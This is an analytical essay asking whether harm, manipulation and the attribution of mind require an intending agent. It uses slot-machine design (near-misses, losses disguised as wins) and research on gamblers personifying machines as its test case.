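# Whether harm and the attribution of mind to machines require an intending agent

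## The question and the terms it turns on

A slot machine takes a stake, shows a set of symbols and pays out when certain symbols line up. Regular players often talk about the machine, and sometimes to it, as if it had a mind. Seneca Learning's *Griffiths on Cognitive Bias*, a set of school revision notes, gives "This machine doesn't like me" as a sample remark from a 1994 study of British players by the psychologist Mark Griffiths. Griffiths recalls that his regular players credited the machine with thought processes and spoke to it as though it could hear them. Crawford Moodie gives a stronger example in his list of the kinds of things players say when researchers ask them to think aloud: "This machine is making me mad on purpose."

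Some players also lose far more money at these machines than they can afford, and spend far too much time on them. Together, the two facts raise the philosophical question of whether any of this requires an agent who intends it. The question also applies to the algorithms behind social media feeds and chatbots. Cardiff University's *Can Machines Manipulate Us?* (2024) observes that pundits, activists and academics now commonly say these algorithms manipulate their users, and the algorithms do not seem to have intentions either.

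A North American slot machine contains a random number generator and a pay table. *Taking the Mystery Out of the Machine*, a brochure for players from the Wisconsin Department of Administration, describes the generator as a tiny computer. The generator determines where the reels stop, and the pay table lists how many credits each winning combination earns.

Harrigan and Dixon (2009), in *PAR Sheets, probabilities, and slot machine play*, used freedom-of-information requests to get the manufacturer's design documents for four games in Ontario. In one of them, Lucky Larry's Lobstermania, a random number generator determines the result of every spin. Ontario had approved several versions of the game that look identical to the player but return, on average, between 85% and 96.2% of the money bet. At a dollar a spin, the average loss is 15 cents on the lowest-paying version and 3.8 cents on the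 highest. A player who feels that one machine treats her worse than its neighbour may therefore be right that she loses more on it on average, because the two machines may be designed to pay back different percentages.

The remark about dislike comes from Britain, where machines worked differently. Harrigan and Dixon quote a British patent for a compensator, a mechanism that tracks the payout ratio game by game and influences the selection of wins to keep the ratio near a preset level. A British player who sensed that the machine was holding back after a run of wins may therefore have had some basis for thinking so, which an Ontario player would lack. But a compensator tracks a ratio and involves no liking or disliking of the player.

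### Four questions

Someone who says that a slot machine "got its hooks into" a friend has said several things at once: that the friend came to harm, that the machine did it, and perhaps that somebody or something was out to get her. It helps to ask separately:

1. Must a thing have a mind for people to attribute one to it?
2. Must an intending agent stand behind a harm?
3. Must an intending agent stand behind manipulation?
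4. Is there always such an agent anyway, namely the designer?

The questions about mind, harm and manipulation concern what is necessary, and a single clear counterexample can refute a claim of necessity. For example, one harm with no agent behind it would show that harm does not require an agent. The question about designers, by contrast, concerns how particular machines came to be as they are, and the answer could vary from one machine to the next.

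Whether manipulation requires an intention is a separate question from whether a machine's designers supply one. Someone who thinks that manipulation requires an intention, and that the designers of a slot machine supply it, will say that the company uses the machine to manipulate its customers. If nobody supplied an intention for some other machine, she has to say that no manipulation took place, however badly the user fared. Someone who thinks that manipulation requires no intention can call a machine manipulative without asking about its makers, and will consider them only when assigning blame.

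### Agents, intentions and attributed minds

An *intending agent* is a being or organisation that has an *intention*, meaning that it has a picture of some effect and acts in order to bring that effect about. A burglar who breaks a window to get into a house has an intention, unlike a branch that breaks the window in a storm. Organisations count because a company can adopt a plan and carry it out even if no single employee has the whole plan in mind.

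The compensator is an awkward case for this definition. It holds the payout ratio near the manufacturer's target much as a thermostat holds a temperature, so one could loosely say that it "wants" the ratio to stay there. But even on that loose reading, it has no representation of the player or of what the payouts do to her, and if it has an aim, that aim is not to keep her at the machine.

Intending an effect also differs from foreseeing it. A dentist foresees that drilling will hurt but does not drill in order to hurt. Designers of gambling machines may know that some players will lose their savings, but that knowledge alone does not show that they built the machines for that purpose.

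*Attribution of mind*, or anthropomorphism, means treating or describing a thing as if it had thoughts, feelings or intentions. Researchers at the University of Debrecen apply the term to anyone who ascribes intentions, emotions and motivations to any form of gambling, whether a lottery ticket or a machine (*Non-problem gamblers show the same cognitive distortions while playing slot machines*, 2023). Attribution in this sense does not require belief. A driver who swears at a car that will not start attributes a mind to it, but probably does not think the car can hear. Remarks like "this machine doesn't like me" are therefore good evidence of attribution but much weaker evidence of what players believe.

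### Harm and wrong

The orthodox account of harm in legal philosophy ties it to interests. In *Harm and Self-Interest*, the American philosopher Joel Feinberg explains that a person has an interest in something when she stands to gain or lose by how it turns out. Some interests are in the means to almost any goal, such as health and enough money, and Feinberg calls these welfare interests. Others are in long-range goals, such as raising a family or producing a book. A passing desire does not create an interest of this second kind. A gambler who loses a spin she badly wanted to win is disappointed, which Feinberg distinguishes from being harmed. If she gambles away her savings, however, she is harmed, because the loss sets back a welfare interest and, through it, much of what else she hoped to do.

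A *harm* is a setback to someone's interests, whatever caused it. A *wrong* is a violation of what others owe someone by right, and only an agent can commit one. Feinberg built his later work on criminal law around this distinction. He thought the law may forbid a harm only if it is also a wrong.

Harm and wrongdoing can each occur without the other. If a river floods and ruins a family's house, the family has suffered a grave harm, but nobody has wronged them unless someone neglected a dam or withheld a warning. If a stranger lets himself into an empty house, sits in an armchair for an hour and leaves everything as he found it, the owner never finds out and is no worse off, but he has wronged her by violating her right to decide who comes in. *Interests, Wrongs, and the Injury Hypothesis*, which credits the example of harmless trespass to the philosopher Arthur Ripstein, treats such cases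 as a problem for the view that an act wrongs a person because it goes against one of her interests. A defender of that view might answer that the owner has an interest in controlling her own house, and that the trespass sets back this interest even though it damages nothing. The reply has some force, but it broadens "interest" so much that the word starts to mean the same as "right".

In a note to the same essay, Feinberg says that impersonal nature or bad luck can block or defeat an interest, but that only human beings can "invade" one, and that the usual legal sense of harm requires an invasion. Anyone asking about machines who uses "harm" in the legal sense has therefore settled by definition that it needs an agent. That agent need not be an enemy. Feinberg allows that a person can invade her own interests, negligently or perversely, and some people would describe a ruined gambler that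 way. He also grants that an earthquake or a plague can do enormous harm in the ordinary sense. The ordinary sense leaves open to argument whether harm needs an agent, and the argument from slot machines depends on that sense.

### Manipulation and the erosion of boundaries

*Manipulation* is influence that is neither force nor honest persuasion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) gives the example of a man, Irving, who has failed to give a woman, Tonya, reasons to do what he wants, so he nags her, makes her feel guilty, exaggerates the advantages of his plan or leads her to doubt her own judgement. Philosophers disagree about whether everything between force and reasoned persuasion is manipulation. A graphic warning about smoking, for example, works partly on the emotions, but few people would call it manipulative. Philosophers also disagree about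 whether manipulation must be intentional. Most include intention in the definition, but a minority do not.

Manipulation is also distinct from harm. The encyclopedia gives the hypothetical example of Tonya, who has decided to leave an abusive partner but feels tempted to return, and Irving, who manipulates her into staying away. She is better off for it, though one can still think he should have found a more honest way to help. Harm can also occur without manipulation, as when a flood ruins a family, so evidence that players come to harm is not by itself evidence that anything manipulated them.

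*Erosion of personal boundaries* has no settled technical meaning. Here it means a weakening of a person's sense of where she ends and the machine begins, and of her control over her time, money and attention. Mollie, a hotel reservationist in Las Vegas who plays video poker, described something close to this to the anthropologist Natasha Dow Schüll in *Addiction by Design*: "You aren't really there— you're with the machine and that's all you're with." Mollie had spent entire paychecks over two-day binges and cashed in her life insurance to keep playing. She was both absorbed and out of control, but a person can be absorbed without losing control, as when a reader forgets herself in a novel for an hour and doesn't regret the time.

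### The argument from the slot machine

In its simplest form the argument has four steps:

1. Gambling machines have no intentions.
2. Gambling machines elicit the attribution of mind, erode personal boundaries and cause harm.
3. So attribution of mind, erosion of boundaries and harm do not need an intending agent.
4. So manipulative patterns of influence do not need an intending agent either.

Almost no one who has seen a pay table will dispute step 1. Step 2 is a claim about players, and each part of it needs evidence, including evidence that the machine contributes to the harm and does not merely attract people who were already in trouble.

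Step 3 works by counterexample. The machine's lack of intentions shows that the *thing that does the harm* need not have any, but an agent may still be needed further back. A flood can do harm with nobody behind it, so harm does not require such an agent. The flood is less useful for the erosion of boundaries, where the examples that come to mind are mostly things people have made.

Step 4, the disputed step, depends on the assumption that manipulation, like harm, can be identified from its effect on a person. Many words for what people do to one another can't be applied on the basis of effect alone. A falling roof tile can kill a man but cannot murder him, and a parrot can utter a falsehood without lying. If "manipulate" belongs with "murder" and "lie", no amount of evidence about harm to players would support step 4, whereas if it belongs with "kill" and "mislead", the slot machine could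 count as manipulating them. The phrase "manipulative patterns" leaves this open, since it can mean patterns that amount to manipulation or patterns that merely resemble what manipulators do.

The *designer reply* is that when a machine seems to manipulate players, the manipulators are really the people who designed or deployed it and meant it to affect players as it does. The machine is then a tool, like a forged letter, and its lack of intentions is no evidence about whether manipulation requires them.

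Slot machines alone are a poor test of this reply because people design every one of them. *Addiction by Design* reports that designing a modern game can involve up to three hundred people, including marketers and mathematicians. A better test would be a machine with a harmful feature that nobody chose. Machine-learning algorithms may provide one, since, according to Cardiff University, they often work in ways their creators never intended.

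## How a gambling machine works on its player

A slot machine acts on its player entirely through a short routine that it repeats hundreds of times an hour. Lucky Larry's Lobstermania, the Ontario game whose design documents Harrigan and Dixon obtained, is a typical video slot, and researchers have described its routine in unusual detail.

### One spin

The player decides how many lines to bet on and how many credits to put on each. A line is a straight or zigzag path across the five reels, and the player wins a prize if the first three symbols on it, counting from the left, match. Five credits on each of the 15 lines make a stake of 75 credits, or $3.75. When she presses the spin button, the machine subtracts the stake from her balance.

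According to *The Near-Miss Effect in Slot Machines* (Pisklak, Yong and Spetch, 2019), the random number generator in a modern slot machine cycles continuously through about 4.3 billion values, at roughly a thousand a second, and the machine uses the value reached at the moment of the bet. A press a fraction of a second later would have brought a different result, but the player can't see the cycle, so she can't time her bet to get a better result.

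The machine next turns numbers into symbols. The Australian Institute of Family Studies explains that each number corresponds to a position on a "reel map", which lists the symbols on each reel in order. The machine then looks up the resulting combination in the pay table, which might award five credits for three Kings.

That determines the payout before the reels stop. *Losses disguised as wins in modern multi-line video slot machines* (Dixon, Harrigan and colleagues, 2010) describes a game whose on-screen reels spin to excerpts from the song "Rock Lobster". If the spin has won nothing, the reels stop and the machine goes quiet. If it has won something, a coloured line joins the winning symbols and a chime sounds while a counter runs up the prize. Some symbols add their own sound, such as a foghorn for the lighthouse. The prize is added to the player's balance, and a button flashes until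 she bets again.

### Speed and the hourly cost

Harrigan and Dixon timed play with the second hand of a watch. Games with mechanical reels allowed a spin about every six seconds, or 600 an hour, and video slot games allowed one about every three seconds, or 1,200 an hour. A player can also stop the video reels early by pressing the button again or touching the screen, which cuts a spin to about a second and a half. This shortens the animation but doesn't change the result, although the player may feel that it does.

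The *house edge* is the share of each stake that the machine keeps on average. A game that pays back 85% has a house edge of 15%. The expected loss from an hour of continuous play is then:

**expected hourly loss = stake × spins per hour × house edge**

At a dollar a spin and 1,200 spins an hour, the 85% version of Lobstermania costs $180 an hour on average, and the 96.2% version costs $45.60. A player who bets the maximum of $3.75 on the 92.5% version can expect to lose $337.50 an hour, and twice that if she stops the reels early every time. Speed therefore raises the cost of an hour's play even if it has no psychological effect. These figures don't show whether it also makes people play for more hours.

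An individual player may find the house edge hard to detect. In *Government Sanctioned "Tight" and "Loose" Slot Machines*, Harrigan and Dixon (2010) simulated 2,000 first-time players who each brought $100 and played a version of the same game with either an 85% or a 98% payback until the money ran out. The median player had much the same experience on both. By the formula, the money should last seven and a half times as long on the 98% version, so a minority of lucky players with very long sessions must account for most of the difference in the averages.

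### Rewards at unpredictable intervals

Psychologists call a rule about when behaviour earns a reward a *schedule of reinforcement*. A working vending machine rewards every payment, while a slot machine follows a *random-ratio schedule*, on which every spin has the same chance of paying regardless of earlier spins. Prizes also vary in size. In Lobstermania, prizes of two or five credits make up roughly 70% to 75% of winning hits, while the top prize is 10,000 credits for each credit bet on the line. The game also has a bonus round that always gives the player frequent wins. It comes up about every 86 minutes for someone betting on one line at full speed, and about every six minutes for someone betting on all fifteen.

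Behaviour that people or animals learn on such a schedule fades slowly once the rewards stop, which psychologists call the *partial-reinforcement effect*. The usual explanation is that the learner has trouble noticing the change. If a vending machine keeps someone's money and delivers nothing, she knows at once that something is wrong and stops paying after a try or two. If a gambling machine pays out on one spin in five, the chance that the next ten spins all lose is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%. A regular player has seen many such runs end, so ten losses in a row give her little reason to think the machine has stopped paying out.

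Pisklak and colleagues saw something like this in an experiment with students. Their game paid on about one play in five for 300 plays, then stopped paying without warning. Many students played more than 100 further times at five cents a play. If the game had still been paying one time in five, 100 straight losses would occur only about once in five billion attempts. The experiment had no comparison group that won every time, so the result is consistent with the partial-reinforcement effect but doesn't test it. About 40% of the students had cashed out before the wins stopped, so those who remained were presumably keener to play.

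A real slot machine eventually pays out again, but a player whose habit persists through long losing runs can lose all her money before it does.

### Near-misses

A *near-miss* is a losing result that looks close to a win, such as two jackpot symbols on the payline with a third just above it. Chance alone produces some near-misses. Suppose a reel has 22 equally likely stops, one of which carries the jackpot symbol. In 22 spins, the symbol lands on average once on the payline, once one place above it, and once one place below it, so it stops just off the line twice as often as on it.

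In 1984 the inventor Inge Telnaes received a patent for a machine in which the reels only display a result that a computer has already drawn. Harrigan (2007), in *Slot Machines*, explains that the computer draws an entry from a hidden table, or *virtual reel*, and that each entry points to one of the 22 stops on the physical reel. Some stops can have many entries and others only one.

Suppose the illustrative reel has a hidden table of 64 entries. The jackpot stop has one entry, the stops on either side of it have five each, and the other 19 stops share the remaining 53. The jackpot symbol now lands on the line once in 64 spins and just off it ten times as often, though the reel looks exactly as it did before. If all three reels work this way, the chance of three jackpot symbols falls from 1 in 10,648 to 1 in 262,144.

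Harrigan reproduces part of an actual 72-entry table in which the highest-paying symbol has one entry, between two groups of five blanks. In 72 spins, the symbol lands on the line once on average, just above it five times and just below it five times. Harrigan stresses that this effect comes from *clustering*, the practice of putting many blanks next to a valuable symbol, and not from virtual reels themselves. A designer could avoid it by allowing only one blank on each side. Clustering does not change the random draw, unlike a method that Nevada banned, in which the machine first determined that a spin had lost and then picked a losing picture to show.

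Video slot machines can produce near-misses without a hidden table. The bonus round in Lobstermania requires a lobster on each of the first three reels. The version Harrigan and Dixon describe has two lobsters on the first reel, five on the second and six on the third, so the player sees many lobsters on the second and third reels that don't trigger the bonus round.

In *Gambling Near-Misses Enhance Motivation to Gamble and Recruit Win-Related Brain Circuitry*, Clark, Lawrence and colleagues (2009) tested whether near-misses make people want to keep playing, using a two-reel game with 40 students. On each of 60 spins, either the student or the computer chose one of six pictures on the left reel, and the right reel then spun. A match on the line won 50 pence. Matches came up on a sixth of the spins, near-misses on a third and clear misses on half. The students found near-misses less pleasant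 than clear misses, but near-misses made them keener to continue when they had chosen the picture themselves, and less keen when the computer had chosen it.

Another 15 volunteers played 180 spins in a brain scanner. Two regions that responded to wins, the ventral striatum and the anterior insula, also responded more strongly to near-misses than to clear misses. Clark and colleagues suggest that gambling may exploit a way of learning that serves people well in games of skill. A darts player who just misses the bullseye has good reason to be encouraged, because her aim may be improving. A near-miss on a slot machine is no reason for encouragement, but the player may feel it anyway if she picked the symbol.

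The experiment measured brain activity and what people said they wanted, and its participants could not lose money. Studies of bodily arousal have similar limits. Many measure *skin conductance*, which rises as the fingers sweat. *The Effect of Losses Disguised as Wins and Near Misses*, a systematic review, found that near-misses were associated with large skin responses in ten of eleven studies. However, *Autonomic responses during Gambling* reports mixed findings on whether those responses are larger than the ones after wins or clear misses.

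Pisklak and colleagues argue that none of this shows people playing for longer, and that the experiments that measured persistence are weaker than their reputation suggests. In one well-known experiment, Kassinove and Schare showed players near-misses on 15%, 30% or 45% of spins, then removed both wins and near-misses. The 30% group played longest, averaging about ten further spins compared with six or seven in the other groups. But a few very persistent players could have raised that average, and there were no near-misses in the final stage to keep anyone playing. Côté and colleagues kept near-misses in the final stage for one group, and that group played longer. In the earlier stage, though, a near-miss had come before every win, so a player who had just seen one had a 75% chance of winning on the next spin, whereas a near-miss on an ordinary machine doesn't help predict the next result.

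In their own experiments, Pisklak and colleagues trained pigeons to peck for food, with three coloured lights in place of reels. They then stopped the food and replaced the wins with either near-misses or "far misses", in which only the last two lights matched the winning pattern. The birds pecked an average of 613 times with near-misses and 784 times with far misses. In a second version the averages were 678 and 573. Neither difference was statistically significant. The experiment with students used the same design, and among the 178 who stayed long enough to be included, the type of miss again made no significant difference. The data were about 2.4 times as likely if near-misses had no effect as if they had one, which is weak evidence.

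A further experiment makes all these results harder to interpret. Eight more pigeons learned that a coloured light meant food, and pecked at it eagerly. Once the food stopped, they didn't keep working longer when the light appeared on 80% of trials than when it appeared on 20%. Pisklak and colleagues conclude that this kind of test is unreliable, and they count that against the older positive findings. The unreliability also weakens their own null results, because a test that can't detect the effect of a light the birds cared about might also fail to detect the effect of a near-miss.

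There is fairly good evidence that near-misses arouse and frustrate players and can make them say they want to continue, but poor evidence that they prolong play. *Gambling and virtual reality* still repeats the stronger claim that gambling increases when about 30% of results are near-misses. Pisklak did not think his findings showed the machines to be harmless. He cautioned in the University of Alberta's *Near misses on slot machines may not encourage continued gambling* (2019) that people may be just as vulnerable to exploitation by other means.

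### Losses disguised as wins

One possible mechanism is the *loss disguised as a win*, a spin that pays back less than its stake but comes with the sights and sounds of a win. Suppose a player bets one credit on each of 20 lines, and one line pays eight credits. The machine plays a fanfare and counts up to eight, even though she has lost 12 credits on the spin.

These results need several lines, because a prize on one line has to be smaller than the total bet on all of them. Dixon and colleagues worked through all 259,440,000 possible outcomes of Lobstermania to find how often each kind of result occurs:

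| Lines played | Wins | Losses disguised as wins | Ordinary losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.1% | 0.0% | 94.9% |
| 5 | 11.9% | 6.0% | 82.1% |
| 10 | 13.3% | 13.8% | 72.9% |
| 15 | 14.2% | 18.4% | 67.4% |

When a player bets on one line, about one spin in twenty ends in a celebration. With fifteen lines, almost one in three does, but more than half of those celebrations are for payouts smaller than the bet. Players tend to choose the maximum number of lines, according to *Losses Disguised as Wins Affect Game Selection on Multiline Slots*, so most of them experience this version of the game.

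To find out how people react, Dixon and colleagues recruited 46 students who had not played a casino slot machine in the past year, because regular gamblers might already have learned to get excited at the sounds. Each student played a real Lobstermania machine for two 15-minute sessions, always betting the maximum, while electrodes recorded heartbeat and skin conductance. The skin data were usable for 40 of them. Skin responses after disguised losses were about as large as those after wins, and both were larger than those after ordinary losses. Heart rate, however, slowed most after real wins, perhaps because real wins set off more symbols and sounds. The students were gambling with money the researchers had given them, and the experiment did not test whether disguised losses made anyone play longer.

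Other studies show that players misremember how often they won. Stop Predatory Gambling's *Why You Keep Losing at Slot Machines* (2013) reproduces a press report on an experiment by Dixon's group in which players won 28 times on average. They estimated 33 wins after playing without sound and 36 after playing with it. In *Measuring Gamblers' Behaviour to Show That Negative Sounds Can Reveal the True Nature…*, Scarfe, Stange and Dixon (2020) paired disguised losses with a negative sound. Players' pauses before the next spin then became more like their pauses after ordinary losses. This is some of the better evidence that the winning sounds disguise the losses, because the amount of money lost was the same.

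There is good evidence that disguised losses excite and mislead players, but the evidence that they prolong play is more indirect. A research excerpt on Boing Boing cites an experiment by Young and colleagues in which people gambled for longer during a losing streak if the game had previously given them many small wins. Disguised losses might have the same effect if players count them as wins, but the excerpt presents this as a prediction still to be tested.

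### Themes, and how much the features explain

Some features that look manipulative have no detectable effect on players. Casinos and gambling sites offer much the same game in many themes, which might keep people playing when they tire of one theme. In *Could the provision of multiple game themes be a neglected gambling product structural characteristic?*, Newall, Hayes and colleagues (2025) tested this online with 990 people in Britain who had played online slots before. Each earned a £5 bonus and could keep it or risk it at 30 pence a spin. Half could switch among four themes and played an average of 21.85 spins, while the others had only one theme and averaged 22.08. The choice of themes had no detectable effect on how long people played or whether they wanted to play again.

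In the same experiment, players were least likely to quit after a disguised loss and most likely to quit after a win. This evidence is only suggestive, because everyone saw the same results in the same order, so Newall and colleagues could not separate the effect of a result from that of how long someone had been playing. They had also excluded people with more severe gambling problems, for their protection, and the £5 at stake was a small sum.

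Newall and colleagues cite a larger study by Auer and Griffiths, who tracked more than 40,000 customers of an online casino. Eight measurable features of the games explained only 7.7% of the variation in how many bets people placed. Most of the differences between players must therefore come from something else, which is a reason not to treat the machine as irresistible. But a feature could still have little effect on most customers and a severe effect on a few, and the number of bets doesn't measure how much each one costs.

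### Nothing in the loop represents the player

People who play these machines form beliefs about them. *A model-based analysis of impulsivity using a slot-machine gambling paradigm* (Paliwal, Petzschner and colleagues, 2014) analysed the choices of 47 men over 200 spins, modelling each man as a learner. In the model, the player estimates his chance of winning and how fast that chance is changing, and he revises both estimates after every spin. This fits many gamblers' reports that they try to work out whether a machine is "hot" and move on when it goes "cold".

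We can describe the machine's side without such estimates. The machine stores a balance, a stake and a choice of lines, draws its numbers, and looks up the result in a reel map and a pay table. It has no record of whether the player is enjoying herself or spending the rent, and neither would change the odds of the next spin. No step compares what she did with a goal and adjusts the game to bring her closer to it. The near-misses come from a fixed table, and a fanfare plays whenever a line pays. If someone wedged the button down and left the room, both would continue at the same rate until the credits ran out.

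## Why players treat the machine as if it had a mind

A slot machine has no moods, so a player's remarks about its moods are evidence only about the player. Psychologists have collected such remarks mainly by the *think-aloud method*, in which people say whatever comes into their heads while they play.

### What players say at the machine

*The Role of Cognitive Bias and Skill in Fruit Machine Gambling* (Griffiths, 1994) compared 30 regular and 30 non-regular players of fruit machines, as slot machines are called in Britain, and found that the regular players made significantly more irrational remarks. Griffiths ran the study in an amusement arcade because he doubted that people gamble the same way in a laboratory. He cites an earlier experiment by Anderson and Brown in which regular gamblers' heart rates rose by about 23 beats a minute in a casino but did not rise significantly in a laboratory.

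Student notes on the study website GoConqr give more detail. Griffiths gave each player £3, enough for 30 plays, and asked them to make it last for 60. He randomly chose half of each group to think aloud into a lapel microphone. Irrational remarks made up 14% of what the regular players said and 2.5% of what the others said, and the regulars also personified the machine significantly more often. One said the machine was "not in a good mood", and another said that starting with only a pound "bluffs the machine".

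The remarks came from only about 15 regular players. All but one of the 30 regulars were men, compared with half of the other group, which may partly explain the difference in what the two groups said. Griffiths classified the remarks himself, without a second coder, arguing that someone who had not been in the arcade would have missed the context. That is a fair point about tone of voice, but he knew his own hypotheses, and a second coder would have guarded against his hearing what he expected to hear. Moodie cites several think-aloud studies by other researchers that found the same general pattern, with regular or problem gamblers making more erroneous remarks than other people.

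When 27 university students each played slot machines, video poker and video amusement games while talking into a microphone, they talked most irrationally at the slot machines. Among the students who normally played slots, 38% of what they said at a slot machine was irrational. The difference between this figure and Griffiths's 14% probably has as much to do with what the researchers counted as irrational as with the players. Both figures also include many kinds of mistake besides personification, such as the *gambler's fallacy*, the belief that a win is due after a run of losses.

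People with no gambling history also talk this way. For *Non-problem gamblers show the same cognitive distortions while playing slot machines*, researchers in Debrecen recorded 14 non-gambling adults playing 90 spins of a simulated machine for virtual credits. They identified 244 remarks that reflected some distortion, most often the gambler's fallacy, an exaggerated sense of control or excitement over near-misses. In the group that lost heavily at first and had its big wins later, 22 remarks treated the machine as a person, but one participant made 14 of them and the other six made eight. The experiment included no problem gamblers, so the comparison in the title also rests on earlier research. The results show that a person can start talking to a slot machine within an hour or so of first using one, and that some people do so far more than others.

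Personification is much less prominent when researchers ask gamblers what they think instead of listening to them play. For *Moderate-Risk and Problem Slot Machine Gamblers*, Hahmann (2016) interviewed 43 people in Toronto whose slot play was a problem or at risk of becoming one, asking each about their beliefs and rituals for an hour or two. She counted anthropomorphism nine times, against 30 for reading meaning into hunches and omens and 29 for the gambler's fallacy. Many interviewees had false beliefs about how the machine worked. One was sure that "they got a timer on those machines". Others thought that a machine in constant use must eventually pay, or that betting the maximum improved the odds.

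Her count may be too low, because her categories overlap. She classes encouraging a machine out loud in the hope of changing the result as a behavioural superstition, and she recorded 20 of those. The notes on Griffiths's study have a similar problem. They list the remark about the machine's bad mood as an excuse for losing and the one about bluffing as an illusion of control, although both also treat the machine as a person. Any exact figure for how often players personify slot machines is therefore not very reliable. It is safer to say that they do it readily during play but seldom mention it first when asked how the machines work.

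### Is it only a manner of speaking?

That contrast supports the objection that a player who says "it hates me" may mean it no more literally than a driver who swears at her car.

The objection confuses three things that can occur separately. A player may *believe* that the machine has intentions, meaning that she would still say so after thinking it over. She may talk about the machine as a person out of a *habit of speech*, because that is a quick and satisfying way to complain. Or her *behaviour* may change, so that she bets differently or stays longer than she would with something she regarded as a mere device. The player who puts in a single pound to bluff the machine is acting on the idea as well as talking about it, though he might still laugh if someone asked whether the machine could really be fooled.

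In *Gaming with Mr. Slot or Gaming the Slot Machine*, Kim and McGill (2011) draw a related distinction between using knowledge of human beings as an analogy, as when people call a brand trustworthy because its products work, and attributing humanlike mental states to a thing. Attributing mental states to a thing brings people closer to seeing it as really human, and Kim and McGill argue that they then also start to expect of it what they expect of other people.

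Think-aloud studies record speech, so they can't show which of these is going on. Hahmann's interviews come closer to showing belief, as does a questionnaire that 15410.ee's *Antropomorfism ja hasartmängukäitumine* (2018), an Estonian summary of Italian research, describes. Regular players agreed more than occasional ones that a slot machine acts on its own intentions and experiences emotions. But even agreeing with such a statement can be partly figurative. Kim and McGill asked participants whether a machine seemed "almost as if" it had free will, and a person can say yes to that without believing anything false.

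The objection is right about many of the remarks, but they may still matter. Kim and McGill describe an IKEA advertisement in which a woman throws out an old lamp, and the camera lingers on it in the rain until the audience feels sorry for it. A man then walks on and tells viewers they are crazy, because the lamp has no feelings. The joke works only because the audience knew this all along and felt sorry for the lamp anyway. If seeing a lamp as having feelings can move people who don't believe it has any, seeing a slot machine as having a mind might move players too, and an experiment can test this.

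### Playing against "her"

*Humanizing Machines* (Riva, Sacchi and Brambilla, 2015) reports four studies that varied how people thought of a slot machine. According to Ronson, in *Human-like Slot Machines Cost Gamblers More Money*, everyone used the same basic program, with one button to spin again and another to quit, and only the description they read beforehand differed. Some read that a mathematical algorithm controlled the machine and would deliver a certain overall number of wins and losses. Others read that the machine decided each result for itself, and that "she may choose to make fun of you" or might want to reward you.

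Both descriptions stated that no strategy could improve the player's chances, according to 15410.ee. A promise of control therefore does not explain why the humanlike version kept people playing.

The researchers told the participants, who were students, that the task was market research on the game's design. They had to spin at least once and could then stop whenever they liked. Fradera (2015) reports in *Slot machines are more addictive when we see them as having human-like intentions* that those who had read about the humanlike machine played significantly longer, often by a third or more, though individuals varied widely. The difference remained when players could exchange their leftover points for sweets or cash, which gave them a reason to stop. Riva and colleagues also found that the humanlike group finished with less because it had played more. On a machine with a fixed house edge,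 playing a third more spins at the same stake raises the expected loss by a third.

These studies provide evidence about behaviour, which the think-aloud studies lack. They also answer part of the objection, since the result is the same whether the students believed the description or simply went along with it. But the experimenters suggested the idea of a mind to the students. The studies therefore show how that idea can affect behaviour once suggested, but not how often players arrive at it unaided or whether a passing "come on, you brute" has a comparable effect.

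The algorithm description also gives players a small warning about gambling, because it says the algorithm is programmed to produce losses. Ronson speculates that thinking about the algorithm makes the game less fun and reminds players that the odds are against them. If so, some of the difference between the groups may come from people in the algorithm group stopping early rather than people in the humanlike group carrying on, though a casino would prefer the humanlike description in either case.

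It is less clear how the effect works. Riva and colleagues propose that people feel a social connection to a humanlike machine, which makes wins and losses more exciting. In one study, the humanlike description was associated with stronger feelings of fun and excitement. Fradera notes that in a larger final study, excited players again played longer, but the humanlike description did not make them more excited. The researchers measured emotion differently in that study, which may explain the difference in results. Fradera also doubts that the results carry over from students to the most compulsive gamblers, some of whom want no opponent.

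A humanlike machine does not attract everyone. Kim and McGill had 61 students write about either a time when they had power over someone or a time when someone had power over them. Each student then saw a picture of a slot machine with three small rectangles on its upper part, arranged as two eyes and a mouth for some students and as a plain bar for the others. Students who had recalled being powerless thought the machine with the face was riskier to play than the one without, while those who had recalled being powerful thought it was less risky.

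Kim and McGill explain this pattern by proposing that people treat a humanlike machine as they would another person, so those who feel powerful expect to get their way with it and those who feel weak expect to lose out to it. A second experiment found the same pattern with skin cancer presented as humanlike, and people's sense of control over the disease accounted for it. The students in the first experiment only looked at a picture and answered questions, so it measured perceived risk, not gambling. Still, there is reason to expect that a description like the one in the Italian studies will attract some players and deter others, which would fit the wide variation among them.

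### Where the tendency comes from

Kim and McGill summarise an influential explanation by the psychologists Epley, Waytz and Cacioppo. On this account, whether a person treats a thing as if it had a mind depends on how easily it reminds her of human beings, how much she wants to understand or predict it, and how much she needs company.

A slot machine has few human features, but its results can resemble human behaviour. A long run of losses followed by a small win can look like someone teasing the player and then relenting. A player who has been teased before will recognise the pattern, even though the random number generator produces it without any plan.

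The wish to understand probably explains more of this behavior. Each spin matters to the player, and she cannot predict it. "It's in a bad mood" gives her an immediate explanation that no result can refute, since a mood can change at any moment. For the same reason, it cannot help her predict the next spin. Unpredictability also leads players to explanations that don't involve a mind. Hahmann's interviewees explained it with timers and hot machines, and one of the Debrecen participants planned to stop the reels at particular moments to see whether a pattern emerged. A player who wants an explanation will accept either a hidden mechanism or a hidden mind, whichever she thinks of first.

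Two gambling experiments give some support to the idea that players look to the machine for company. In the first, people who had just relived a socially painful experience played a real online slot machine for longer than people who had relived a physically painful one. In the second, researchers made some participants feel excluded, then described the machine as either humanlike or an inanimate object. Excluded participants gambled longer than the others when the machine was described as humanlike, but not when it was described as an inanimate object. We would expect this result if lonely players were getting some company from the machine. The first experiment is harder to interpret because nobody had told those players that the machine was like a person. Social pain may have led them to see it that way, or they may only have wanted a distraction.

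The tendency may also have an older and more general cause. Reinecke, in *Humanizing Chatbots Is Hard To Resist*, describes the theory that evolution favoured seeing agents too often over seeing them too seldom. Someone who hears a rustle in the grass is safer suspecting a predator, because a false alarm does little harm and a missed predator can kill. She also cites a classic experiment by Heider and Simmel, who asked people to watch a short film of moving shapes and write down what happened. Only one participant described it in purely geometric terms, while the rest wrote about fights, chases and attempts to escape.

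The film is slightly awkward evidence that people can attribute a mind without an intending agent, because somebody arranged the movements of those shapes. Slot machines have the same drawback, and Riva and colleagues suggest that the industry deliberately sells "a challenge against a mind" through its characters and film tie-ins. Natural objects are better examples. Kim and McGill mention Piaget's observation that young children talk of angry clouds and happy suns. A cloud has no mind, and nobody designed it to look angry. The answer to the first of the four questions is therefore that people can attribute a mind to a thing that has none, even when nobody intended them to.

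### Looking for a culprit

None of this explains why so many of the remarks are accusations. Players complain that the machine dislikes them or is making them angry on purpose, and they often have reason to complain because most spins lose.

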